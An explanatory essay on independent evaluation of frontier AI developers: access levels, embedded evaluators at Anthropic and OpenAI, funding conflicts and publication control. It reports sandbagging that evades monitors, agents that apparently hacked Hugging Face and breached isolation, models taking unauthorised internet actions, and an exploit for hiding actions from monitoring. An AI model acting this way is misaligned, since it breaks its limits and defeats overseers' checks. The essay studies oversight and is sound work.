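Based on the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public reports that the model had automated a key field. Anthropic seems to have been right about Opus 4.6, but it could have run the same survey about a more dangerous model, received similar answers and published much the same argument.

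Without an outside reviewer, readers would have seen a reassuring conclusion backed by a survey, and might well have accepted both. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and wrote a second review to cover the changes. METR's reviews contributed to accountability, even though it could not order corrections.

### Four companies at once

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published that May, METR gathered evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and made its own assessment rather than starting from a developer's argument. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including raw chains of thought, and shared private information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going. METR assessed companies rather than releases, so it could cover unreleased models.

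METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It grouped the evidence into means (what harmful things the agents were able to do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the company's safeguards). The evidence came from METR's own tests, information from the companies, their system cards, and the three-week exercise in which a METR employee attacked Anthropic's monitoring.

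METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious security and monitoring. It expected this to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the pilot the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date, which may well be true given how much the companies shared. But METR also says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. Any company could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its private information, so an outsider can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. The companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR disclosed these changes only when it considered the missing material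 highly relevant to its conclusions.

To keep good relations with the four companies, METR tried not to invite comparisons between them and left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its assessment. Readers therefore learn a good deal about the risk across the companies, but not which one handles it worst.

### Checking whether a developer kept its promises

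METR did not try in any of this work to check step by step whether a developer had followed its framework. A developer could do well in METR's tests and reviews even if it had skipped a test it promised to run or released a model before the right person approved it.

Evaluators sometimes check a developer's conduct during a review. In October 2025, METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions of Anthropic's report and confirmed that Anthropic had accurately marked what it removed. METR could verify this directly, but for the assumptions on its list, it had to rely largely on what Anthropic told it.

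In May 2025, Aidan Homewood and colleagues proposed a more systematic check in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They expect compliance reviews to make companies follow their frameworks more often and to give people inside and outside the company some assurance of compliance. They also expect drawbacks, since reviews cost money, could leak sensitive information and could damage a company's reputation if the findings are bad. They set out minimalist to comprehensive options for who does the review, what the reviewers can see, how they judge compliance, when they do it, how much the public learns and what the company does with the findings.

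Reviewers would need different skills to check different promises. An accountant could check whether a risk report arrived on time. A reviewer would need to know how to run model tests to notice, as Anthropic's own staff did after the first year of its framework, that the testers had left out basic techniques.

Anthropic's plan for a yearly outside review of its procedures comes closest to the proposal, but no large developer appears to have published the full findings of such a review. OpenAI's "when available and feasible" promise is too loose for anyone to check, so even a reviewer with every document would have to report that rather than certify that OpenAI had kept it.

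## What access evaluators need

A compliance reviewer who can use only a developer's public product can check very few of the promises in its framework, because most of them concern things customers never see, such as who approved a release or how the company monitors its own agents. The table lists the five main kinds of access evaluators can have, from shallowest to deepest. A developer that grants one kind usually grants those above it too.

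| Access | A claim the evaluator can test | A claim the evaluator cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | The filters block requests for help with biological weapons | The model underneath is below the threshold for biological weapons |
| A version without safeguards | The model scores below a stated level on tests of dangerous ability | The model was not doing badly on purpose |
| Reasoning records and fine-tuning | The low scores reflect low ability | The company monitors its own agents as its framework describes |
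| Internal documents and interviews | The company ran the tests it promised, and the right person approved the release | The safeguards in the documents work in practice |
| Live internal systems | The monitoring covers the agents it should, and somebody acts on the alerts | The company will delay a future model if it cannot control the risk |

Anyone with access to the public product can prove that a filter fails, because one successful jailbreak is enough. To measure the model's underlying abilities, an evaluator needs a version without safeguards. Even that version may do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

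Evaluators check for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, by reading the model's chain of thought or by fine-tuning it on a few examples of the task. If its score jumps after so little training, it probably already had the ability. Reading the chain of thought may be becoming less effective. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra, when prompted to sandbag, could do so in ways that evaded even monitors designed to catch it.

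Documents and interviews let an evaluator examine the company as well as the model. METR (2026) had this level of access in May, when it found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. But a document shows only what the company believes about its safeguards. To check a record stating that a monitor covers every agent, the evaluator has to run an agent on the live system and see whether the monitor detects it.

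Nobody can test the last claim in the table, because the evidence does not exist yet. An evaluator can only look for signs of preparation, such as a plan for how the company would operate during a delay.

### What the assurance levels require

Readers of an evaluator's report also need to know how much confidence its conclusions deserve. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for this purpose. The levels differ in how much private information the auditor sees, how much the auditor relies on the company's word, and how much of the company the audit covers.

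- At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about one particular system. The paper recommends this as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- Level 2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and an assessment of risks across the whole company. The paper sets it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- Level 3 goes further in the same direction, with fewer assumptions and more of the company's systems and decisions under examination.
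- At level 4, the auditor can rule out the possibility that the company is deceiving them about anything significant.

Brundage and colleagues consider levels 3 and 4 currently infeasible for technical and organisational reasons. This seriously limits enforcement, because an auditor at level 2 could find that a company had misread its own rules or forgotten a test, but might not catch a company that kept false records.

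Staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper, and all three organizations would get more work if developers took its advice. But the paper rates the best practice of January 2026, which included these organizations' own work, at level 1, so its main purpose can't have been to flatter them.

They also want every finding to include its assumptions and to expire when those stop being true. Developers change their systems so often that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

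### Why internal use created the demand

Until recently, most outside evaluators tested models through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model over the internet. This made sense when the main worry was what a customer might do with a released model. Developers now also use their most capable models as agents that write code, run experiments, and train and monitor other models. Such an agent may have fewer guardrails than the public version and may be able to access the company's model weights or start a training run.

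How dangerous an agent is depends on what it can reach and who is watching it. An evaluator testing the same model from outside the developer doesn't learn either of these things. The developer could build a copy of its internal environment for outsiders, but Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders would struggle to verify the copy and that the original changes constantly.

The attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026 made evaluators' access a public issue. It happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR reported the same month that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, although the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. They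 seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents from their own internal testing within weeks. An outside test scheduled just before release would have come too late to prevent them. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outsiders "employee-like access".

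More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It calls for embedded evaluators at all frontier developers to be able to examine the models and how developers train, use and oversee them. It also calls for evaluators to disclose what access they had, since a reader can't interpret a report that found no problems without knowing what the evaluators were allowed to examine.

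### The first embedded assessments

By then, evaluators had worked inside Anthropic once and OpenAI twice. The table compares these assessments with the arrangement Anthropic began in October.

| Assessment in 2026 | Evaluators | Time | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's monitoring, March | One from METR | Three weeks | Part of the live monitoring and security systems | Did not report on how staff review alerts |
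| The Hugging Face attack, July and August | Two from METR, one from Redwood Research | Six days on site | Transcripts of the agents' work and their message board | No access to the model involved |
| OpenAI's monitoring, 21 July to 11 August | One from METR, one from Redwood | Three weeks | Code, documents and some technical staff | Evaluators did not verify the repairs |
| Anthropic, from October | Six from METR | Ongoing | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture |

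METR called one of the weaknesses it found at Anthropic "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. This is good evidence for embedding evaluators, because a remote tester would probably have missed it. However, the March exercise was small. It examined which agents the monitors covered and how well the monitors recognised harmful behaviour, but METR's account does not mention whether employees received the alerts and reviewed them in time.

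The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had the hardest job and the least time. OpenAI at first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had to examine roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries on the agents' message board. If all three worked every day, each would have had to read about 67,000 entries a day to cover the message board alone.

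The three researchers gave much of the reading to AI agents, which cost about $400,000 in API credits. Their report warned that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' analysis often missed key details or was wrong and overconfident. The researchers also estimated that about a tenth of the original activity was missing from the transcripts.

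Being on site helped the researchers find out how OpenAI had put together the data it gave them and get a more complete set of transcripts. They could read the reasoning of the model that had carried out the attack, but they could not query the model, so they could not test an explanation by putting it back in the same situation. Their account of what the agents did is probably more reliable than their account of why they did it.

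OpenAI's monitoring pilot began the day after the company traced the attack to its own agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two evaluators had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. They assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked.

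OpenAI says it has since fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. The public must therefore rely on OpenAI's account to judge whether the monitoring now works.

### How to design an embedded assessment

Charnock and colleagues ask how developers could build on these pilots. Four of their seven design questions concern access: what evaluators examine, how they get information, how long they stay and when they come.

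On scope, they recommend three areas as a minimum:

- monitoring, meaning whether monitors cover the important activity, recognise harmful behaviour and get alerts to a reviewer quickly enough;
- security controls and permissions, meaning whether agents can escape their restrictions or obtain data, credentials and computing power that their tasks do not require;
- alignment, meaning whether models deceive people or cheat at any stage of their development, and whether the methods for preventing this are likely to work on stronger models.

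The paper leaves other subjects, such as the security of model weights, for later. The three it covers are enough to test many of a framework's promises about internal use, but they do not replace a compliance review.

Evaluators need information from infrastructure, people and documents, because an employee may remember a decision that nobody wrote down, and the system may not behave the way everyone remembers. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as senior alignment researchers or employees who do similar risk assessments. They also want developers to provide anything else evaluators request unless there is a specific reason to refuse, and to explain any refusal so that evaluators know what is missing.

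Evaluators can have access for a fixed period, for a flexible period, or continuously. A fixed period is easiest to plan, but it ends on schedule even if the evaluators have just found something alarming. The paper recommends continuous access because monitoring and permissions change constantly, with flexible, repeated visits as a temporary substitute.

Timing matters most when evaluators have only temporary access. A developer that chooses the date can tidy up first or wait until a controversial model has been released. Regular visits reduce this control, unannounced visits remove nearly all of it, and a serious incident can trigger an extra investigation. Evaluators with permanent access can start investigating whenever they like, which makes timing much less of a problem. The paper's remaining design questions concern contract terms, publication, and whom evaluators should tell about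 a serious problem.

### Six METR employees at Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the closest so far to what Charnock and colleagues recommend. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. It therefore wants evaluators to see the private evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

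UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This encouragement could matter as much as the laptops and office space, because employees who fear getting into trouble will answer an evaluator's question but probably won't mention that a different question would have been more useful.

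METR is the only outside evaluator with employee-level access at Anthropic. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations, those in the second receive more information, and those in the third have employee-like access. Evaluators in higher tiers also have broader rights to publish. SecureBio, which has first-tier access, is checking a single chapter of the August risk report, the one on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

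Outside evaluators scrutinize misaligned agents and automated research, METR's specialities, most deeply, and biological weapons much less. That may be the right priority, since an evaluator can learn a lot about biological risk from the model alone. But Anthropic's ASL-3 protections against biological weapons also include exemptions for trusted users and security against theft, which SecureBio can hardly check by reading one chapter of a report.

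### Later arrangements at OpenAI and Google

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. It says they will see some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The terms appear in thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, to assess whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
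- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks. A second, broader assessment of monitoring depends on further agreement.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and both sides intend a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027.
- Goodfire, a laboratory that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

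Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) argues that evaluators should try to verify or disprove what a developer claims about safety. Apollo's assessment is organised around four such claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. This approach gives the public a definite answer to a specific question, but evaluators may never look at a danger that none of the claims mentions, and finding such dangers is one of the main reasons to put people inside a company.

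The terms allow much less access than Altman promised. Apollo's staff may speak freely only to employees on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

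OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Those are fair points about a first attempt. But the contact rule is bad, because the employee with the most important information for an evaluator may be especially reluctant to let OpenAI know they shared it.

OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than the assessment METR proposed in October. For that kind of assessment, METR wanted access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". Access to a single training run, even the largest, would be only part of that.

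Thezvi also objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the biggest gap for enforcing frameworks. The assessors may find that a safeguard is weak, but nobody is assigned to compare the company's conduct with its Preparedness Framework. Thezvi still welcomes the programme because the partners are credible and OpenAI started it voluntarily.

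Google does not appear to have announced anything comparable, although Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is among the executives who have called for embedded evaluators, according to the Forum's letter. Google's latest known experiment is a pilot with AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage runs, in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", according to company researchers quoted in MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Normally, an evaluator that tests a model on the developer's computers reveals its questions, and the developer could then train the next model to do well on them. Hiding the prompts makes model tests more trustworthy, but it does not let anyone see how Google monitors its agents. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have also expressed general support for embedded assessments, without any published terms so far.

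### Trade secrets, security and staff time

Developers have three main reasons to limit access. The first is that evaluators might learn trade secrets and take them to a competitor. People who work in a developer's office overhear conversations and notice things outside their assignment, so the developer can't fully control what they learn.

Charnock and colleagues collect protections from industries with similar problems. The company can supply the computers, log what evaluators do, limit their permissions and screen any material that leaves. It can also seat them away from unrelated work and require a cooling-off period before they join a competitor. Certain senior American bank examiners, for example, must wait one year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. With strong enough rules, an evaluator could pose less risk than an ordinary employee, who may be able to join a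 rival immediately.

That answers most of the objection, but METR works with several competing developers at once, which no employee does, and a cooling-off period doesn't address this. METR has to keep each company's information separate internally. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which restricts information to a closed group within the organisation. The developers have to trust METR to enforce these restrictions.

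Protecting secrets can also reduce safety. A new architecture might give a model more control over its chain of thought, which would make the monitors that read it less reliable. METR's staff at Anthropic may not see the architecture. They can test how well a finished model controls its reasoning, but they will find it harder to explain a change or predict the next one. A narrow exclusion is reasonable for information this valuable to a competitor, if METR can say publicly when the exclusion hinders its work.

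The second objection is security, and two incidents at METR in 2026 show that the worry is reasonable (METR, 2026). In March, somebody broke into a researcher's personal server and stole a key to METR's account for public models. The thief used it for three weeks and ran up about $600,000 of usage, which the developer had been providing for free. METR was slow to notice because its normal work also involves very heavy usage and many error messages.

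In May, hackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to phish its staff. Around the same time, METR accidentally left a database vulnerable, which could have exposed unpublished results. The database was supposed to hold nothing sensitive, but it included some data from restricted models. An independent security researcher found and reported the vulnerability.

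METR and its security consultants believe that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. METR calls both incidents near misses and has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal ones and improved its monitoring. It deserves credit for publishing all this, but the good outcome in May was partly luck. One outsider had to tell METR that hackers were targeting it, and another had to tell it about the database.

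These incidents are a better argument against remote access than against embedding, because both involved keys and data on computers outside the developers' control. In the OpenAI pilot, someone who broke into METR's systems would not have gained access to the devices or what was on them. Charnock and colleagues count this protection as one of the main benefits of working on site, especially for evaluators who need to access a model's internals or fine-tune it.

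Outside testing can also cause accidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that, in the incidents the company disclosed on 30 July, Claude models reached the internet because a third party's test environment was misconfigured. The British AI Security Institute reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the Institute's tests. An initial scan of METR's evaluations found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone. Developers therefore have good reason to set security conditions for evaluators, but their own record this year gives them little basis for insisting that testing is safer without outsiders.

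The third and weakest objection is that giving evaluators access takes staff time. The developer has to vet the evaluators, set up their accounts, negotiate the contract and answer questions. Much of this resembles hiring an employee, and developers could reduce the rest with standard contracts and a single person to coordinate each visit. Some of the evidence from an assessment might also be useful for the summaries of internal risk that California requires. OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Evaluators might not have prevented it, but an assessment that prevented one such incident would justify many hours of staff time.

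### Whether six people can examine Anthropic

Security professionals quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* disagreed about the METR arrangement. John Strand, who owns a security company, called it the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs also welcomed it but wrote that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Krell replied that those banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expected six people with employee-level access to spend most of their time keeping up with the material an employee has to read.

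Krell is right that six people can't examine everything. METR's 11-week study of research acceleration covered a single question, and at that pace a team could study four or five questions a year. The Hugging Face investigation also suggests that evaluators can't yet rely on AI agents to read what they don't have time to read themselves.

A small team can still discourage violations if it chooses what to look at. Suppose the six could check a random tenth of the decisions that a framework governs, and would recognise any skipped test they saw. They would have a 10% chance of catching a single skipped test, but if the company skipped 20 in a year, they would have about an 88% chance of catching at least one. A small team is therefore much more likely to detect repeated violations than a single one, even though a single violation may matter most.

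Sampling works only if the company can't steer evaluators away from the weak spots. METR's staff at Anthropic seem to have enough freedom to sample this way. Apollo has the same number of people at OpenAI, but its approved list of contacts and four agreed claims will make it harder to look where OpenAI does not expect.

Anthropic could make the team larger, and Krell thinks the number of evaluators should grow as the models become more capable, but more evaluators would be hard to find. Six people may already be a quarter of METR's technical staff. If METR also sent six people to each of OpenAI, Google and Meta, it would have nobody left to build new tests.

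## Who pays evaluators and who controls what they publish

Developers choose which evaluators to give access to. An evaluator whose findings embarrass a developer may not get access again, so it has something to lose even if the developer has never paid it.

An evaluator can depend on a developer in six main ways. The developer may pay it, or give it free computing credits to run the models. The evaluator or its staff may own shares in the developer. The evaluator may do other business with the developer, such as helping clients adopt its products. It may need the developer's permission to test the next model. Its staff may have worked for the developer, or may hope to work there.

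Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator can easily meet the first condition by forbidding its staff to own shares in the company. Its dependence on the developer for permission to test the next model is much harder to remove, because only the developer can grant that permission.

### METR's donors and its need for access

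METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. This rule probably costs it a lot of money, since many of those employees are rich and worried about AI.

METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED, the conference organisation. METR also lists as donors the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Sijbrandij Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. The British AI Security Institute has also given money, and METR earns a little from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

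METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in commitments. That funding should make it easier for METR to turn down work offered on bad terms.

Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Some of the investor ties are real. Jane Street, a METR donor, has invested in Anthropic. So has Jaan Tallinn, the main funder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to METR. Both could lose money if METR damaged Anthropic's reputation. But METR has many other donors and has published serious criticism of Anthropic's risk reports, so these ties seem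 to influence it much less than payment from Anthropic would.

The free credits are worth a lot. The thief who stole METR's key in March used about $600,000 of credits in three weeks, and the AI agents that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack cost about $400,000. METR could now afford to buy some credits itself, but it could not buy its access to unreleased models.

METR's need for future access has already affected its work. In their report on the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood acknowledged worrying that they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* relays their admission that this worry influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They stood by the findings, and they deserve credit for disclosing the pressure. METR was thinking about how developers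 would react even though OpenAI had not paid it.

Staff moving between evaluators and developers is a harder problem than staff owning shares. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and METR's researchers could probably earn far more at the companies they study. But people who have worked at a developer often understand its systems best, so an evaluator that refused to hire them would be less competent. METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its assessments. Outsiders have to rely on that promise, because METR also applies its confidentiality levels to information about its funding and its relationships with developers.

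### Accenture, which also helps sell Claude

Accenture has a much closer relationship with Anthropic. They announced on 18 September 2026 that Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes attacking the models to expose flaws and testing their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

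Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

The fee is probably a smaller problem than Accenture's practice of helping clients adopt Claude, because a report that Claude was dangerous could make those clients reluctant to use it. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture, the resulting $200 million a year would be only about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. Faculty is also not well separated from the rest of the company, since Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, is also Accenture's chief technology officer.

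Accenture employs about 799,000 people, so it could build a large team faster than METR, and it knows how businesses use AI. It also has about 9,000 clients, who would be angry if it hid a serious fault in a product they were using. It therefore has a reason to be honest about dangers to customers, but less reason to be honest about dangers that arise inside Anthropic.

Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent. It acknowledges that this arrangement is not ideal and says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

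### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

The open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum appeared on the same day as the Accenture announcement. By mid-October it had more than 200 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. They want developers to accept at least five conditions:

- Evaluators have full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. Developers do not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find.
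- Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them explain where they disagree, with one another or with its staff.
- Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak freely to the developer's board. The developer has a limited time to request redactions, and only for reasons such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
- The developer does not retaliate over unflattering findings, for example by suing, and evaluators have funding that would survive such findings.
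- Evaluators have the access of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

Accenture fails the first condition because of its other business with Anthropic. A developer could still pay an evaluator with no such business, as long as the fee did not depend on the findings. But that evaluator would want to be hired again, which could make it lenient. The fourth condition would help, but the signatories do not say where the money should come from.

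The Forum offers a standard called AEF-1 as one example of acceptable terms, and names METR, Transluce and SecureBio as early adopters. People from all three signed the letter in a personal capacity. Their organisations would benefit if developers had to turn away competitors like Accenture, although that does not make the conditions wrong.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether it matters who pays an auditor comes from pollution control. In Gujarat, India, certain industrial plants had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers and the regulator changed this arrangement for a random half of 473 plants.

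At these plants, the auditor's incentives changed in several ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer choose a friendly one.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure known as back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

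Under the old system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. They reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the difference came from the incentives and not from hiring more honest people.

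The plants with the reformed audits also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat results are a good reason to worry about any evaluator that the developer both chooses and pays. But the researchers changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. METR has removed only the developer's payment. Developers still choose their evaluators, and nobody routinely repeats METR's work inside a company, so the Gujarat results don't show that removing the payment is enough to make an evaluator independent.

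A central pool would be fairly easy to copy. If a developer with $70 billion in annual revenue paid in 0.1% of it, the pool would receive $70 million a year, about as much as all the commitments METR reported in August. Someone other than the developers would have to decide how to spend the money.

Random assignment is harder because evaluators specialise. Gujarat had many auditors who could all take the same measurements, but Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, could not take over SecureBio's work on biological weapons. There may be only two or three competent organisations for each subject. An independent body could still pick one of them, which would achieve the main purpose of stopping developers from choosing their own evaluators.

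For some tasks, a second evaluator could back-check the first by rerunning a sample of the tests, or by reading some of the same transcripts to see whether it notices the same things. The developer would have to give another outside group access, but the first evaluator would know that someone might discover a careless or overly generous judgement.

The comparison is poor in other respects. Auditors in Gujarat measured a physical quantity against a legal limit. Two honest evaluators can disagree about whether the same evidence shows that a model would sabotage its developer, so leniency is much harder to show. The Gujarat regulator could also close plants, which probably explains why the dirtiest ones cut their pollution most. More truthful reports about AI developers may have less effect if nobody can penalise the developers for what the reports reveal.

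### Who decides what the public reads

A developer can also prevent an evaluator from disclosing its honest conclusions. The confidentiality agreement for METR's early pilots would have allowed this. Terms have since improved, but unevenly.

| Engagement | What the developer controlled | What the evaluator could publish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | All disclosure, under a confidentiality agreement | Nothing as of right |
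| Risk report on four companies, May 2026 | Which private evidence METR could disclose | METR's own conclusions |
| The Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | Redactions of non-public information | A detailed report, with a statement about what was missing |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | A chance to review and edit METR's summary | A final text that METR approved |
| OpenAI's monitoring, October 2026 | Redactions that the evaluators could not independently disclose | A broad summary of a 61-page report |
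| METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Narrowly defined redactions | Findings without prior approval, and objections to redactions |
| Apollo inside OpenAI, from November 2026 | Redactions, and confirmation of what employees say | Two reports, with an explanation of how redactions affect them |

For the May risk report, METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which private evidence METR could use in the public version but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement.

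METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of the Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI, but said the report had lost nothing else important to their conclusions. Some of these changes probably improved it, but when most people read only the summary, a developer can make a finding much less noticeable by getting the emphasis changed, without having the finding deleted. For Claude Opus 5.5, Tom's Guide notes that METR disclosed that Anthropic had a chance to edit the summary, so readers could at least take that into account.

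OpenAI's monitoring pilot had the worst terms of any recent engagement in the table. The public summary did contain bad news, including an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, as The Straits Times reported. But readers could not tell whether OpenAI had removed a minor detail, such as a server name, or a serious finding. METR and Redwood accepted these terms for a pilot and said they expected more transparency in future.

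### From a promise to a contract

In September, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

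Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are normal between technology companies, but almost everything an evaluator learns inside the company is confidential, so the clause can give the developer a veto over what the evaluator publishes.

Another idea under discussion was to bar evaluators from working inside more than one developer at a time. This would protect trade secrets, but if it applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator with only one developer to study would also depend more on that developer.

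The three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing also differ in publication rights, according to NDTV. Evaluators in the first tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second can publish without approval, but Anthropic can make redactions, which they can publicly challenge. METR is in the third tier and has publication rights similar to those in the second. It can publicly question a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed.

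Anthropic says it wants to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work and establish a working relationship. A newcomer might well misunderstand an internal system, but Anthropic could correct mistakes by commenting on a draft, without a veto. The tiers also give evaluators a reason to be agreeable. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after its current review, so SecureBio is trying to win Anthropic's trust while judging Anthropic's work.

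Faculty's publication rights are also more limited than METR's for now. Faculty is the evaluator with the strongest business reasons to please Anthropic, and if Anthropic can veto its reports, it is also one of the least free to publish.

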